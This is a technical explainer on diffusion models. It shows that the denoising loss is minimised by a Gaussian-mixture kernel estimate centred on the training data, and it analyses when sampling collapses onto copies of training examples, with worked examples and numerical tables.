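# Trained score functions as Gaussian-mixture kernel models, and what this implies about memorisation

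## Diffusion models, denoisers and kernel estimates

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns from a finite set of examples, usually images, to produce new items of the same kind. During training, a program adds random noise to the examples and adjusts a neural network to remove it. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time, until a clean image remains. Stable Diffusion and other well-known image generators work this way, and engineers have also applied the method to audio and video.

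When a diffusion model is trained on a finite dataset, the best possible solution to the training problem has an exact formula, and a model that followed this formula would generate only its training examples. Yet networks trained on large datasets produce new images. One approach to explaining this describes the trained network as a kernel model, a formula that keeps the training examples and builds each output from them, weighting each example by its similarity to the input.

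### From data to noise and back

Take a training example x₀, written as a vector of d numbers. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has d = 3,072. Adding noise at level σ gives

x = x₀ + σz,

where z is a vector of independent draws from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1). Write p(x; σ) for the probability density of the noised data. At small σ this density is a slightly blurred version of the data distribution, and at large σ it is practically a plain Gaussian. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, work in this convention and let σ run from 80 down to 0.002, for images whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.5. Many other papers also shrink the data while adding the noise, so that x = αx₀ + sz. Dividing by α recovers the form above with σ = s/α.

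The score function is the gradient of the log density of noised data, ∇ log p(x; σ). At each point x, it points in the direction in which the density rises most steeply. Taking the gradient of the logarithm removes the density's normalising constant, which is intractable for images, and this is much of the reason for working with the score.

A denoiser D(x; σ) is a function that estimates the clean x₀ from the noisy x. Many different x₀ could have led to the same x, so the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is their average, each weighted by its probability given x. For this best denoiser, Tweedie's formula holds:

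∇ log p(x; σ) = (D(x; σ) − x) / σ².

The formula follows from writing the density p(x; σ) as an average of Gaussian bumps of width σ, centred on the possible values of x₀. The gradient of each bump is the bump times (x₀ − x)/σ², so dividing the gradient of p by p gives the average of (x₀ − x)/σ² given x. The average of x₀ given x is D, so the score is (D − x)/σ², the denoiser's correction to x divided by σ². The statistician Herbert Robbins first reported the formula in 1956, according to *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), which uses it to correct the largest of many noisy estimates, since these tend to be too large.

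Training looks for a denoiser by trial and error. The program picks an example x₀ and a noise level, adds noise, runs the network D_θ with parameters θ, and lowers the squared error

‖D_θ(x₀ + σz; σ) − x₀‖²,

averaged over examples, noise and noise levels, with a weight for each level. This is the denoising score matching loss. Some networks predict the noise z instead of the clean image, which changes only the bookkeeping: a noise prediction ẑ amounts to the denoiser x − σẑ and the score −ẑ/σ. The loss cannot reach zero, as Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, point out, because the noise is continuous and a noisy image does not determine its origin. How much there is to learn depends on σ. Karras and colleagues found that training lowers the loss substantially only at intermediate noise levels. At very high levels the best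 answer is close to the average of the dataset whatever the input, and at very low levels there is hardly any noise to find.

Tweedie's formula holds for any distribution of x₀. If each x₀ were a new sample from the distribution of all natural images, the best denoiser would give the true score. In practice x₀ comes from a fixed training set, and the best denoiser for that set gives the score of the noised training set.

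Generation needs only the score. Let σ fall gradually, and move x according to

dx/dσ = −σ ∇ log p(x; σ) = (x − D(x; σ)) / σ.

If x starts with density p(x; σ) at the highest noise level, this flow gives it the right density at every lower level, and at σ = 0 it is a sample from the data distribution. In practice, a computer follows the flow in finite steps. A plain step from σ to a lower level σ′ gives x′ = (σ′/σ)x + (1 − σ′/σ)D(x; σ), a blend of the current point and the denoiser's estimate, so a step straight to zero returns the estimate itself. Karras and colleagues used a refined version of this step to generate 32 × 32 pixel images with 35 network evaluations each. The starting noise is the only source of randomness in this method. Other samplers add fresh noise during sampling and in theory reach the same distribution.

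A distribution with two equally likely values, −1 and +1, gives a simple example of the flow. Its best denoiser is tanh(x/σ²). At σ = 10 and x = 5 the denoiser returns 0.05, close to the mean of the two values, because with that much noise x gives little information about which value it came from. At σ = 0.5 and x = 0.5 it returns 0.96, close to +1. Karras and colleagues drew the flow's paths for this case. The paths run almost straight towards the mean while σ is large, bend within a narrow range of noise levels, and then run almost straight to one of the two values.

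### Kernel methods on three data points

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2h²) equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, over a distance set by the bandwidth h. Suppose the training data are three points on a line, at 0, 1 and 4.

A kernel density estimate puts the same bump, with area 1, on each point and averages the bumps. With bandwidth h = 1, the estimated density at 2.5, in the gap between 1 and 4, is 0.09. With h = 0.25 it is about 0.00000002, and nearly all the probability lies close to the three points. The bandwidth determines whether the estimate fills the gaps between examples or concentrates around them. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) identifies this bandwidth with the noise level of a diffusion model, because adding Gaussian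 noise of size σ to a finite list of points gives the kernel density estimate with h = σ.

Nadaraya-Watson regression uses a kernel-weighted average to predict an output instead of a density. Suppose the three points have outputs 2, 3 and 7. The prediction at x = 1.5 is the average of these outputs, each weighted by the kernel between 1.5 and its point, with the weights scaled to sum to one. With h = 1 the weights are 0.26, 0.71 and 0.04, and the prediction is 2.88. A bandwidth of 0.25 puts almost all the weight on the point at 1 and returns its output, 3.00. A bandwidth of 10 gives 3.98, close to the outputs' unweighted mean of 4. If each point's output is the point itself, the average becomes a denoiser. At x = 1.5 and h = 1 it returns 0.85, and (0.85 − 1.5)/1² = −0.65 is the slope of the log density estimate there, as Tweedie's formula requires.

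Kernel machines are more flexible. In the definition that Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, uses, the output is

y = g(Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b),

with learned coefficients aᵢ, a constant b and an optional nonlinear function g. Without g and with b = 0, the coefficients 0.36, 2.71 and 6.97 reproduce the outputs 2, 3 and 7 exactly for h = 1, and the prediction at 1.5 is 2.81. Here the weights need not sum to one, and they may be negative. Far from all the data, at x = 10, this machine returns practically zero, whereas the kernel-weighted average still returns 7, the output of the nearest point. An average can never leave the range of the stored outputs.

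### Tests for copying

Memorisation means that a model generates copies or near-copies of its training examples. Two rules for counting copies are in common use.

The simpler rule counts a generated image as memorised if its Euclidean distance to the nearest training example is less than one third of its distance to the second nearest. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, took the rule from Yoon, Choi and colleagues, in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize*, and kept the factor of one third because it agrees well with what people perceive as a copy. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (2026) still uses the rule, noting that it does not require an exact match. The factor is a convention, and Merger and Goldt also count copies with the stricter factor of one tenth.

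The rule is relative, so it accepts a wider range of samples as copies around isolated points. Around the isolated point at 4, every sample between 3.25 and 5.5 counts as a copy, while around the point at 1, which has a close neighbour, only samples between 0.75 and 1.5 do. If the training set contains near-duplicates, the rule misses slightly imperfect copies of one because they are also close to the other. Euclidean distance between pixels is also a crude measure, because a copy shifted sideways by a few pixels can be far from its original. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) makes the general point that nearest-neighbour tests need a meaningful distance, which is hard to find for high-dimensional data.

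The other rule compares learned features instead of pixels. Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, trained a network, SSCD, to find altered copies of pictures on photo-sharing platforms. SSCD learns to map versions of one image that have been cropped, blurred, recoloured or overlaid with text and emoji to nearby vectors, and different images to distant ones. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Pizzi and colleagues count two images as copies only if they come from the same two-dimensional source, so two photographs of one statue are not copies. For diffusion models, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, count a generated image as memorised if its similarity to any training image exceeds 0.6, and Marion and Wu use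 the same threshold.

This threshold is also a choice. Zhang and colleagues note that pairs above 0.4 already look very similar. With a threshold of 0.5, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports matches for about 1,200 images, or 1.2%, of a collection generated from real users' prompts. Some of these images matched only because their textures were simple, and the search probably missed other copies. Small percentages from either test are therefore uncertain, and percentages from different tests can't be compared directly. Trends are more reliable, since Gu and colleagues found that the factors they studied affected memorisation in the same way under alternative measures.

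### Novelty and fidelity

A test for copies is not enough to establish generalisation, because a model that outputs pure noise always passes it. Marion and Wu therefore split the loose notion of generalisation into novelty, the absence of copies, and fidelity, the agreement of the samples with the true data distribution. Generalisation requires both. Pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity, and a model that replays its training images has high fidelity but no novelty.

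The usual quality scores do not distinguish models that copy their training images from models that generate new ones. The most common score, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the statistics of generated and real images in the feature space of an image classifier. Gu and colleagues observe that FID is close to its optimum when a model copies a large part of its training data. Comparing the generated images with held-out real images does not help much. Marion and Wu trained networks on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and measured the distance from the generated images to both the training images and unseen test images. The two distances stayed nearly equal throughout training, even as the models shifted from generating new images to copying. The training and test sets come from the same distribution, so a set of generated images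 that is close to one is also close to the other. A good FID is therefore weak evidence that a model's images are new, and the copy rate does not measure how realistic they are. A model may also do both, since Merger and Goldt found networks that produce copies as well as new images.

### Three claims in one phrase

"A trained score function is a Gaussian-mixture kernel model" can mean three things, which need different evidence.

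The description of a score function as a kernel model can be a claim about the loss. On a finite training set, the function that minimises denoising score matching is the score of the exact mixture, an equal-weight Gaussian mixture with one component of width σ on each training example. This theorem is about an unrestricted minimiser, so it does not establish whether a given network gets near it. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) adds that the true score does not minimise this loss, so training a large enough network with a strong enough optimiser moves it away from the true score.

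The claim that a trained network is a kernel model can be a claim about gradient descent. Domingos proved that, for very small learning rates, the output of any differentiable model trained by gradient descent equals its initial output plus a sum over the training examples, each weighted by a kernel. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the result to optimisers used in practice, including Adam, for the expected output and up to an error proportional to the learning rate. The kernel is the path kernel, which compares how the network's parameters affect its output at two inputs. It is not a Gaussian bump, and two images far apart in pixels can be close under it. The coefficients also change with the input, unlike those of an ordinary kernel machine. The result therefore does not show that a trained model is a kernel density estimate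 in the ordinary sense, with identical positive bumps on the data points, although Domingos concluded that every probabilistic model trained by gradient descent is a form of kernel density estimation. The sum exists whether or not a network copies its training data, so its existence alone does not show that the network has memorised.

Finally, the claim can be a prediction that some modified mixture gives nearly the same output as a particular trained network on the same noisy input. The mixture might have wider bumps, for example, or bumps on image patches instead of whole images. No theorem guarantees this match for the networks in use. Researchers test it by computing both outputs over many inputs and noise levels and reporting r², the share of the variance in the network's output that the mixture formula predicts. An r² of 1 is a perfect match, and a negative value means the formula does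 worse than guessing the mean. The result can differ between networks and between noise levels.

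## The training loss is minimised by a Gaussian mixture centred on the training data

The claim about the loss follows from one elementary fact: the number with the lowest average squared distance to a set of values is their mean. Take n training examples x₁, …, xₙ and a single noise level σ. At that level the denoising score matching loss of a denoiser D is

L(D) = (1/n) Σᵢ E_z ‖D(xᵢ + σz; σ) − xᵢ‖²,

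where E_z stands for the average over all possible draws of the noise z. Karras and colleagues work out its minimiser for a finite dataset, and the steps below follow theirs.

### Squared error at one noisy input

Noised copies of xᵢ have a Gaussian density around it, N(x; xᵢ, σ²), which is proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²). Averaging over the noise therefore amounts to integrating over x with this density:

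L(D) = ∫ (1/n) Σᵢ N(x; xᵢ, σ²) ‖D(x; σ) − xᵢ‖² dx.

The value of D at a point x affects the integrand only at that point. If D may be any function at all, its best value at each x is a separate small problem. A Gaussian is positive everywhere, so the same noisy x could have come from any of the training examples, and the denoiser has only one output to offer for all of them. The integrand is a convex quadratic function of that output. Its derivative vanishes when

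Σᵢ N(x; xᵢ, σ²) (D(x; σ) − xᵢ) = 0,

and the only solution is a weighted average of the training examples:

D*(x; σ) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x; σ) xᵢ, with wᵢ(x; σ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖²/2σ²).

This is the empirical denoiser. Its weights come from the softmax function, which exponentiates a list of numbers and divides each result by the total. As Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026) point out in *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*, wᵢ is the probability that x came from the Gaussian centred on xᵢ. D* is therefore the posterior mean, the average of the clean image given the noisy one, when the only possible clean images are those in the training set. An image that occurs twice in the set receives twice the weight.

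Tweedie's formula turns this denoiser into a score:

(D*(x; σ) − x)/σ² = Σᵢ wᵢ(x; σ) (xᵢ − x)/σ².

Each term on the right is an arrow from x to a training example, scaled by 1/σ². The sum is the gradient of the logarithm of

pₙ(x; σ) = (1/n) Σᵢ N(x; xᵢ, σ²),

the exact mixture. This mixture is the kernel density estimate with bandwidth σ, and D* is the matching Nadaraya-Watson average.

In ordinary density estimation, a statistician picks a bandwidth to suit the data, and Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*, note that classical kernel estimates avoid memorisation through careful choice of bandwidth. A diffusion model instead has a separate estimate for every noise level σ, and generation passes through all of them, down to a σ close to zero, however few training examples there are.

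The result also holds for networks that predict the noise or the score instead of the image. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value*, show that the losses for these targets differ at each noise level only by a constant factor.

### Two training points

With training points at −1 and +1, the weight on +1 is 1/(1 + exp(−2x/σ²)). The denoiser is this weight minus the weight on −1, which simplifies to tanh(x/σ²), the function that produces the curved paths in the previous section. The table uses the input x = 0.2 at decreasing noise levels. Its last column gives the lowest loss any denoiser can reach at each noise level, averaged over all inputs.

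| σ | Weight on +1 at x = 0.2 | Denoiser at x = 0.2 | Score at x = 0.2 | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.003 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 8.6 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | almost 1 | almost 1 | 80 | below 10⁻²² |

At σ = 1 and above, the two bumps merge into a single peak at zero, and the score at 0.2 points weakly back towards it. Below σ = 1 there are two peaks, and the score at 0.2 points more strongly towards +1 as σ shrinks. The input is only slightly closer to +1 than to −1, with distances of 0.8 and 1.2, but the weights depend exponentially on the squared distances divided by σ², so the weight on +1 approaches 1 as σ shrinks. Both weights exceed 0.01 only when x is within about 2.3σ² of zero. This distance is 2.3 at σ = 1 and 0.023 at σ = 0.1, where the denoiser is practically a step from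 −1 to +1.

The weights can still tie exactly. Baptista and colleagues place the two training points in a plane, at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). At every point on the vertical axis, the two weights are equal at all noise levels, so the denoiser returns the midpoint (0, 0), which is not a training example.

### Vincent's equivalence

The link between denoising and the score of a kernel density estimate is older than diffusion models. Vincent (2011), in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Denoising Autoencoders*, wanted to explain why it helps to train networks to restore corrupted inputs. Score matching, a method due to Hyvärinen, fits a model by bringing its score s(x) close to the score of the data. Applied to a kernel density estimate, the natural objective is the average of

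‖s(x) − ∇ log pₙ(x; σ)‖²

over points x drawn from pₙ. Computing the target at a single x takes a sum over the whole training set. Vincent proved that one can replace it with the score of a single bump, (xᵢ − x)/σ², where xᵢ is the example that produced x, and that the objective then changes only by a constant.

Expanding the two squares shows why. The terms in ‖s‖² agree because both objectives average over the same noisy points. The cross terms agree because pₙ∇ log pₙ equals ∇pₙ, which is the average of the bumps' gradients, N(x; xᵢ, σ²)(xᵢ − x)/σ². The remaining terms do not contain s. A network trained on one noisy example and its origin at a time therefore learns, on average, the score of the entire mixture.

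Diffusion training sums this objective over many noise levels. Baptista and colleagues prove that any continuous positive weighting of the levels gives the same minimiser, since each level can be minimised separately. They require the constant to be finite for the equivalence to hold. The single-bump target is −z/σ, whose average squared length, d/σ², grows without bound as σ goes to zero. Weighting each level by σ², as noise prediction does, cancels this growth.

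### Why the loss stays above zero

For the denoiser, the same algebra splits the loss into two parts:

L(D) = ∫ pₙ(x; σ) ‖D(x; σ) − D*(x; σ)‖² dx + ∫ pₙ(x; σ) Σᵢ wᵢ(x; σ) ‖xᵢ − D*(x; σ)‖² dx.

Training can reduce the first part of the loss to zero. The second part is the spread of the possible origins of x around their average, which does not depend on D. Gu and colleagues derive the equivalent split for the score. Xu and colleagues write the second part as the average of ‖x₀‖² minus the average of ‖D*‖², so it depends only on the dataset and the noise level. In the two-point problem, a loss of 0.45 is the minimum at σ = 1 but far above the minimum at σ = 0.3.

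Xu and colleagues estimated the floor for three image collections: CIFAR-10, FFHQ-64 (faces at 64 × 64 pixels) and ImageNet-64 (a larger and more varied set of photographs at that size). It is close to zero below a critical noise level, rises quickly above it, and levels off at the variance of the data. The critical level is lowest for CIFAR-10 and highest for FFHQ-64. They explain that images lie closer together when they have fewer pixels or belong to a larger collection, so their noised copies begin to overlap at a lower σ.

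A rough calculation for CIFAR-10 shows how high these noise levels are. With a standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel and 3,072 pixel values, two images picked at random are about 39 apart. At σ = 2, where the noise is four times as strong as the image, a noised copy lies about 111 from its original and about 118 from a typical other image. These distances differ by only 6%, but the difference of their squares divided by 2σ² is about 192, so the original outweighs the other image by a factor of roughly e¹⁹². At σ = 10 the factor is only about 2,000, and the other 49,999 images together outweigh the original. Near neighbours are closer than random pairs, so the original outweighs them by a somewhat smaller factor. Still, at σ = 2 the best denoiser for the training set can identify the source of an image that looks like pure static to a person.

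Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models trained in the lazy high-dimensional regime* that, at a fixed noise level, this leftover uncertainty is exponentially small in the dimension d when the number of examples grows in proportion to d. Ordinary regression often has noisy labels, and stopping training early keeps a model from fitting that noise. Here there is almost no such noise, so the harm in fitting too well comes from the target itself, the empirical denoiser.

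### Conditions for exactness

The derivation relies on choosing the output at each x and noise level independently, which requires a sufficiently rich function class. If D must be linear in x, the same loss is minimised by the Wiener filter, which for the two-point data is x/(1 + σ²). At x = 0.2 and σ = 0.3 it returns 0.18, whereas the empirical denoiser returns 0.98. The class need not contain every function. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues use a universal kernel class, which can approximate the empirical denoiser arbitrarily closely, and they remark that nothing in it forbids memorisation. A real network has finitely many parameters, which its outputs at all inputs and noise levels share.

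Training must also reach the minimum. Merger and Goldt state both requirements, infinite capacity and training to optimality, when they identify a diffusion model with a kernel density estimate. The second requirement is hard to meet because the first part of the loss multiplies each squared error by pₙ(x; σ), so errors barely affect the loss where noised training examples almost never fall. In the two-point problem at σ = 0.1, replacing the optimal denoiser's steep step around zero with a straight ramp from −1 at x = −0.5 to +1 at x = 0.5 reduces the slope at zero from 100 to 2, yet raises the loss by less than one billionth. The minimiser is unique, but smoother functions that differ from it in the gaps between examples can have almost the same loss. A later section reports how close networks in use come to the minimiser.

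The last condition is that the loss averages over every possible z, which is why it determines the best denoiser at every x. If training instead used only ten fixed noisy copies of each image, the loss would constrain the denoiser at only 10n points. A flexible function could return the right original at each of them, reach zero loss and take any values elsewhere. Standard training draws fresh noise at every step, so a long run approaches the full average. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues idealise it as gradient descent in continuous time on the averaged loss. They point out that fitting this loss is much harder than fitting one label per example, since the model has to match a function across all the noised copies around each training image.

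### The softmax as attention

Attention is the operation by which a transformer, the network design behind current language models, combines pieces of its input. It compares a query vector with a list of key vectors by dot products, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and returns the weighted average of a list of value vectors. The empirical denoiser has nearly this form already. Expanding ‖x − xᵢ‖² gives ‖x‖² − 2x·xᵢ + ‖xᵢ‖², and since ‖x‖² is the same for every i, it cancels in the normalisation. What remains is

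wᵢ ∝ exp((x·xᵢ − ‖xᵢ‖²/2)/σ²).

The noisy image is the query, the training examples are both keys and values, and σ² is the softmax temperature, which sets how evenly the weights spread. The term ‖xᵢ‖²/2 corrects for the length of each example and cancels if all the examples have the same length.

*Transformer-Based In-Context Score Operator Learning for Diffusion Models* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns this resemblance into a theorem. The model takes n example images, a noisy image and its noise level, and must return the score of the distribution the examples came from, even if that distribution was absent from training. The paper constructs a transformer with five blocks, each with up to n attention heads, that outputs the kernel-weighted average exactly, provided that the length of the noise vector z is within a chosen bound. The transformer's parameters implement the comparing,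 normalising and averaging, and do not depend on the examples, so everything specific to a distribution comes from the input.

The theorem shows that such parameters exist, but not that training finds them. It also concerns a network that receives the examples as input. An ordinary image generator receives only the noisy image, so it would have to store the training set in its parameters to compute the same average.

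The paper also bounds how well the score can be learned from n examples. For data on a surface of dimension k, the part of the bound that comes from having finitely many examples shrinks as n raised to the power −2/(k + 6). With k = 10, halving this part requires 256 times as many examples.

The paper's training procedure differs from the usual one. Each step draws n + 1 examples from a distribution, shows the network n of them and adds noise to the remaining one. The network has to recover a new draw rather than one of the n examples it can see, so the exact mixture on those examples generally no longer minimises the loss, unlike in the derivation above.

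## What sampling from the exact mixture produces

A sampler that uses the empirical denoiser D* at every noise level follows the flow dx/dσ = (x − D*(x; σ))/σ, and it ends on a training example. Baptista and colleagues analyse this flow by replacing σ with s = −ln σ, which grows without limit as the noise falls to zero. In this variable the flow is

dx/ds = −(x − D*(x; σ)).

The point x always moves towards D*, at a speed equal to its distance from D*. D* moves too, because the softmax weights depend on x and σ. As in the earlier example with two values, x first heads for the mean of the dataset and then, as σ falls, turns towards fewer and fewer examples.

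### Convergence to one example

Baptista and colleagues divide space into Voronoi cells, one for each training example. The cell of xᵢ contains every point that is closer to xᵢ than to any other example. Suppose x lies in this cell, and its squared distance to each other example exceeds its squared distance to xᵢ by at least δ². Then every other example has a weight below exp(−δ²/2σ²). Once σ is well below δ, D* practically equals xᵢ, and x can no longer leave the cell. From a noise level σ₀ in this range, the solution of the flow is approximately

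x(σ) − xᵢ = (σ/σ₀)(x(σ₀) − xᵢ),

so the distance to the training example shrinks in proportion to the noise and vanishes with it.

Baptista and colleagues prove that a trajectory from any starting point stays bounded and can only approach a training example or a boundary between cells. In their example of two training points in a plane, a trajectory that starts on the vertical axis, where the two weights are equal, stays on that boundary and ends at the midpoint. They conjecture that a trajectory from a random Gaussian start has probability zero of ending on a boundary, and their simulations agree. With 20 training points in the plane, 30 trajectories converged to training points at the predicted rate.

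The defining property of the flow supports the conjecture. If the starting points follow the exact mixture at the highest noise level, then the points at each lower σ follow pₙ(x; σ). As σ goes to zero, this density puts all its mass at the training examples, so the trajectories that end elsewhere have a total probability of zero. Starting from a plain Gaussian instead slightly changes how often each example comes up, but the probability of those trajectories stays zero. Each example comes up with probability 1/n, or very nearly, so sampling amounts to picking a training image at random.

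### Stopping the sampler early

Samplers usually stop at a small positive noise level σ_min. The output then follows pₙ(x; σ_min), the distribution of a randomly chosen training example plus Gaussian noise of size σ_min. *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model* (Li, Chen and Li, 2024) proves that a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step produces output as close as desired to a kernel density estimate of the training data, provided it starts from enough noise and stops late enough. Closeness here is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the sampler starts from unlimited noise and never stops early, every sample is a training example.

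At the usual stopping level, the remaining noise is invisible. Karras and colleagues stop at a noise level of 0.002, which moves a 32 × 32 colour image by about 0.11 in Euclidean distance, while two random CIFAR-10 images are about 39 apart at the same pixel scale. Stopping much earlier leaves visible noise. A final denoising step would remove it but would return D*, which is either a single training image or, if several images still share the weight, their blurred average.

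Baptista and colleagues show that penalising large scores during training has a similar effect to early stopping. They add the squared length of the score to the loss, weighted by c/σ². The minimiser is then the empirical score multiplied by σ²/(σ² + c), which stays bounded as σ goes to zero. The rescaled flow is the same as before, except that it ends after a finite time. Once one example has all the weight, the distance to it shrinks in proportion to √(σ² + c), so a displacement of order √c remains. In their test with 20 training points in the plane, all of 1,000 samples ended within 0.01 of a training point when c was 0.00001 or less, and most did not when c was 0.01 or more. The corresponding values of √c are 0.003 and 0.1. The penalty prevents exact copies, but the flow still moves towards individual training points and stops short of them.

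### The noise level at which one example takes over

The weights can concentrate long before σ reaches zero. In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) calculate the noise level at which this happens when both n and d are large, and they call the change "collapse".

Take data from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions and a noised training example x = x₁ + σz. The unnormalised softmax weight of its source x₁ is exp(−‖z‖²/2), which is about e^(−d/2), because the squared length of z is close to d. Now add up the weights of the other n − 1 examples. The average of exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) over a random example xᵢ is the density of the noised data at x, multiplied by (2πσ²)^(d/2). The noised data are Gaussian with variance 1 + σ², and ‖x‖² is close to d(1 + σ²), so the sum is about

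n · (σ²/(1 + σ²))^(d/2) · e^(−d/2).

The source and all the other examples together have equal weight when n(σ²/(1 + σ²))^(d/2) = 1, or n^(2/d) = 1 + 1/σ². The collapse level is therefore

σ_c² = 1/(n^(2/d) − 1).

Replacing the sum of exponentials with its average needs justification, because the two can be far apart when rare terms dominate the average. The terms that matter here come from examples about as far from x as its source, a distance of σ√d. The expected number of such examples is n(σ²/(1 + σ²))^(d/2), up to factors that matter little in high dimensions. Above σ_c there are very many, and the average is reliable. Below σ_c there are typically none, and the other examples together weigh even less than the formula suggests. Biroli and colleagues justify this step with the random energy model, a simple model of how a liquid turns into a glass, in which the training examples correspond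 to the frozen states of the glass.

Their published formula uses a process that shrinks the data while adding noise, x = e^(−t)x₀ + √(1 − e^(−2t)) z. The collapse time is

t_C = ½ log(1 + σ_data²/(n^(2/d) − 1)),

where σ_data² is the variance of the data within one Gaussian cluster. Dividing x by e^(−t) gives the noise level σ² = e^(2t) − 1, and therefore σ_c² = σ_data²/(n^(2/d) − 1). This agrees with the derivation above for unit variance. Biroli and colleagues derived it for two well-separated clusters, whose separation does not appear in the result because examples from the other cluster contribute a negligible share of the weight.

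For n = 50,000, the number of training images in CIFAR-10, the formula gives σ_c = 11.9 at d = 3,072 and 1.36 at d = 50, in units of the data's standard deviation. At σ = 11.9 the data contribute only 0.7% of the variance of x, so the input looks like pure noise. Yet as σ falls below this level, the exact mixture leads the sampler to one training example, and the remaining steps only remove noise from it. The collapse is sharp only in the limit of infinite dimension. At d = 3,072, each 10% fall in σ near the collapse level raises that example's weight, relative to the rest, by a factor of about ten.

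### The sample size that the mixture needs

Above the collapse level, the exact mixture and the noised true distribution are practically the same. A sampler that stops there produces a genuine sample from the data distribution plus noise of size σ. For the result to be both new and clean, σ_c has to be small compared with the data. Solving the formula for n gives

n = (1 + 1/σ_c²)^(d/2),

which grows exponentially with d.

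| Dimension d | σ_c for n = 50,000 | Examples needed for σ_c = 1 | Examples needed for σ_c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 32 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| 50 | 1.36 | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ |
| 3,072 | 11.9 | about 10⁴⁶² | about 10³⁰⁷⁹ |

The formula is an approximation for large d, so the row for d = 10 is rough. In high dimensions, more data lowers the collapse level very little. Halving it at d = 3,072, from 11.9 to 5.9, would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ examples. Even then the sampler would return copies if run to σ = 0, because σ_c is positive for any finite n.

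Ordinary density estimation has the same difficulty. *A solvable generative model with a linear, one-step denoiser* (Halder, 2024) compares σ_c with the bandwidth that minimises the expected squared error of a Gaussian kernel density estimate. Both are close to σ_data · n^(−1/d) when ln n is much larger than d, but they differ outside that range. At d = 50 and n = 50,000, the best-bandwidth formula gives 0.78, below the collapse level of 1.36.

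### A small score error and blurred copies

Li and colleagues use the exact mixture as a counterexample to the common practice of judging diffusion models by their score error. Standard theorems guarantee that the samples nearly follow the true distribution if the average squared error of the score is small. Li and colleagues prove that the empirical score meets this condition when the number of training examples, n, is large enough. The output distribution is then accurate, but the model makes each sample by adding noise to a training example. For Gaussian data, their proof requires n proportional to d/(ε²(2δ)^((d+4)/2)), where ε² is the permitted squared error and δ is the diffusion time at which the sampler stops. For data within a ball whose squared radius is proportional to d, the required n grows as e^(O(d)/δ)/ε². In a two-dimensional simulation, the squared error fell roughly as 1/n,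 as the theorem predicts.

The counterexample shows that a small distance between distributions is no evidence of novelty. However, "copy" is a poor description of the samples that the theorem covers. Below the collapse level, the bumps of the mixture fill only a tiny part of the volume that the noised true distribution fills, so the two distributions are far apart. When they are close, the sampler must have stopped above the collapse level, where many other training examples are about as close to the sample as its source is. The one-third rule would rarely count such a sample as memorised. Li and colleagues show CIFAR-10 images that are plainly blurred copies, but 50,000 images are far too few for the empirical score to be accurate in 3,072 dimensions. A weaker conclusion still holds. An error bound that applies only down to δ does not constrain the score at lower noise levels, and a sampler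 that continues below δ with the empirical score will eventually collapse.

### Collapse in trained networks

Biroli and colleagues also give a collapse criterion for non-Gaussian data. At noise level σ, the noised copies of one example fill a region whose volume is proportional to σ^d, and n separate regions fill n times as much. Collapse occurs when this total equals the volume that the noised true distribution fills, which is the exponential of its entropy. For standard Gaussian data that volume is proportional to (1 + σ²)^(d/2), which gives the same σ_c as before. For real images the true entropy is unknown, so they estimate it from the exact mixture, and the estimate is accurate down to the collapse level.

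They tested the entropy criterion on networks trained with 2,000 ImageNet images, at 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 pixels, and with 200 larger images from LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes and objects. In one measurement they copied a half-finished trajectory, let both copies continue with independent noise, and recorded how often they ended on the same training image. In the other they recorded the last time the nearest training image changed. In all three datasets, the average time of this last change was the point at which the copies agreed in about 60% of cases, and it matched the collapse time that the criterion predicted. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the criterion also holds for models of discrete data.

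These experiments support the theory only for networks that come close to the exact mixture. Biroli and colleagues had to keep the training sets small, because with more images their networks could not represent the steep empirical score at low noise. The formula predicts collapse for larger training sets too.

### Low intrinsic dimension and uneven density

The problem remains even though images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. If the data lie in a flat k-dimensional subspace, noise perpendicular to it adds the same amount to every squared distance ‖x − xᵢ‖² and cancels in the softmax. The collapse formula then holds with k in place of d, so the value of 1.36 applies to data that vary in only 50 directions.

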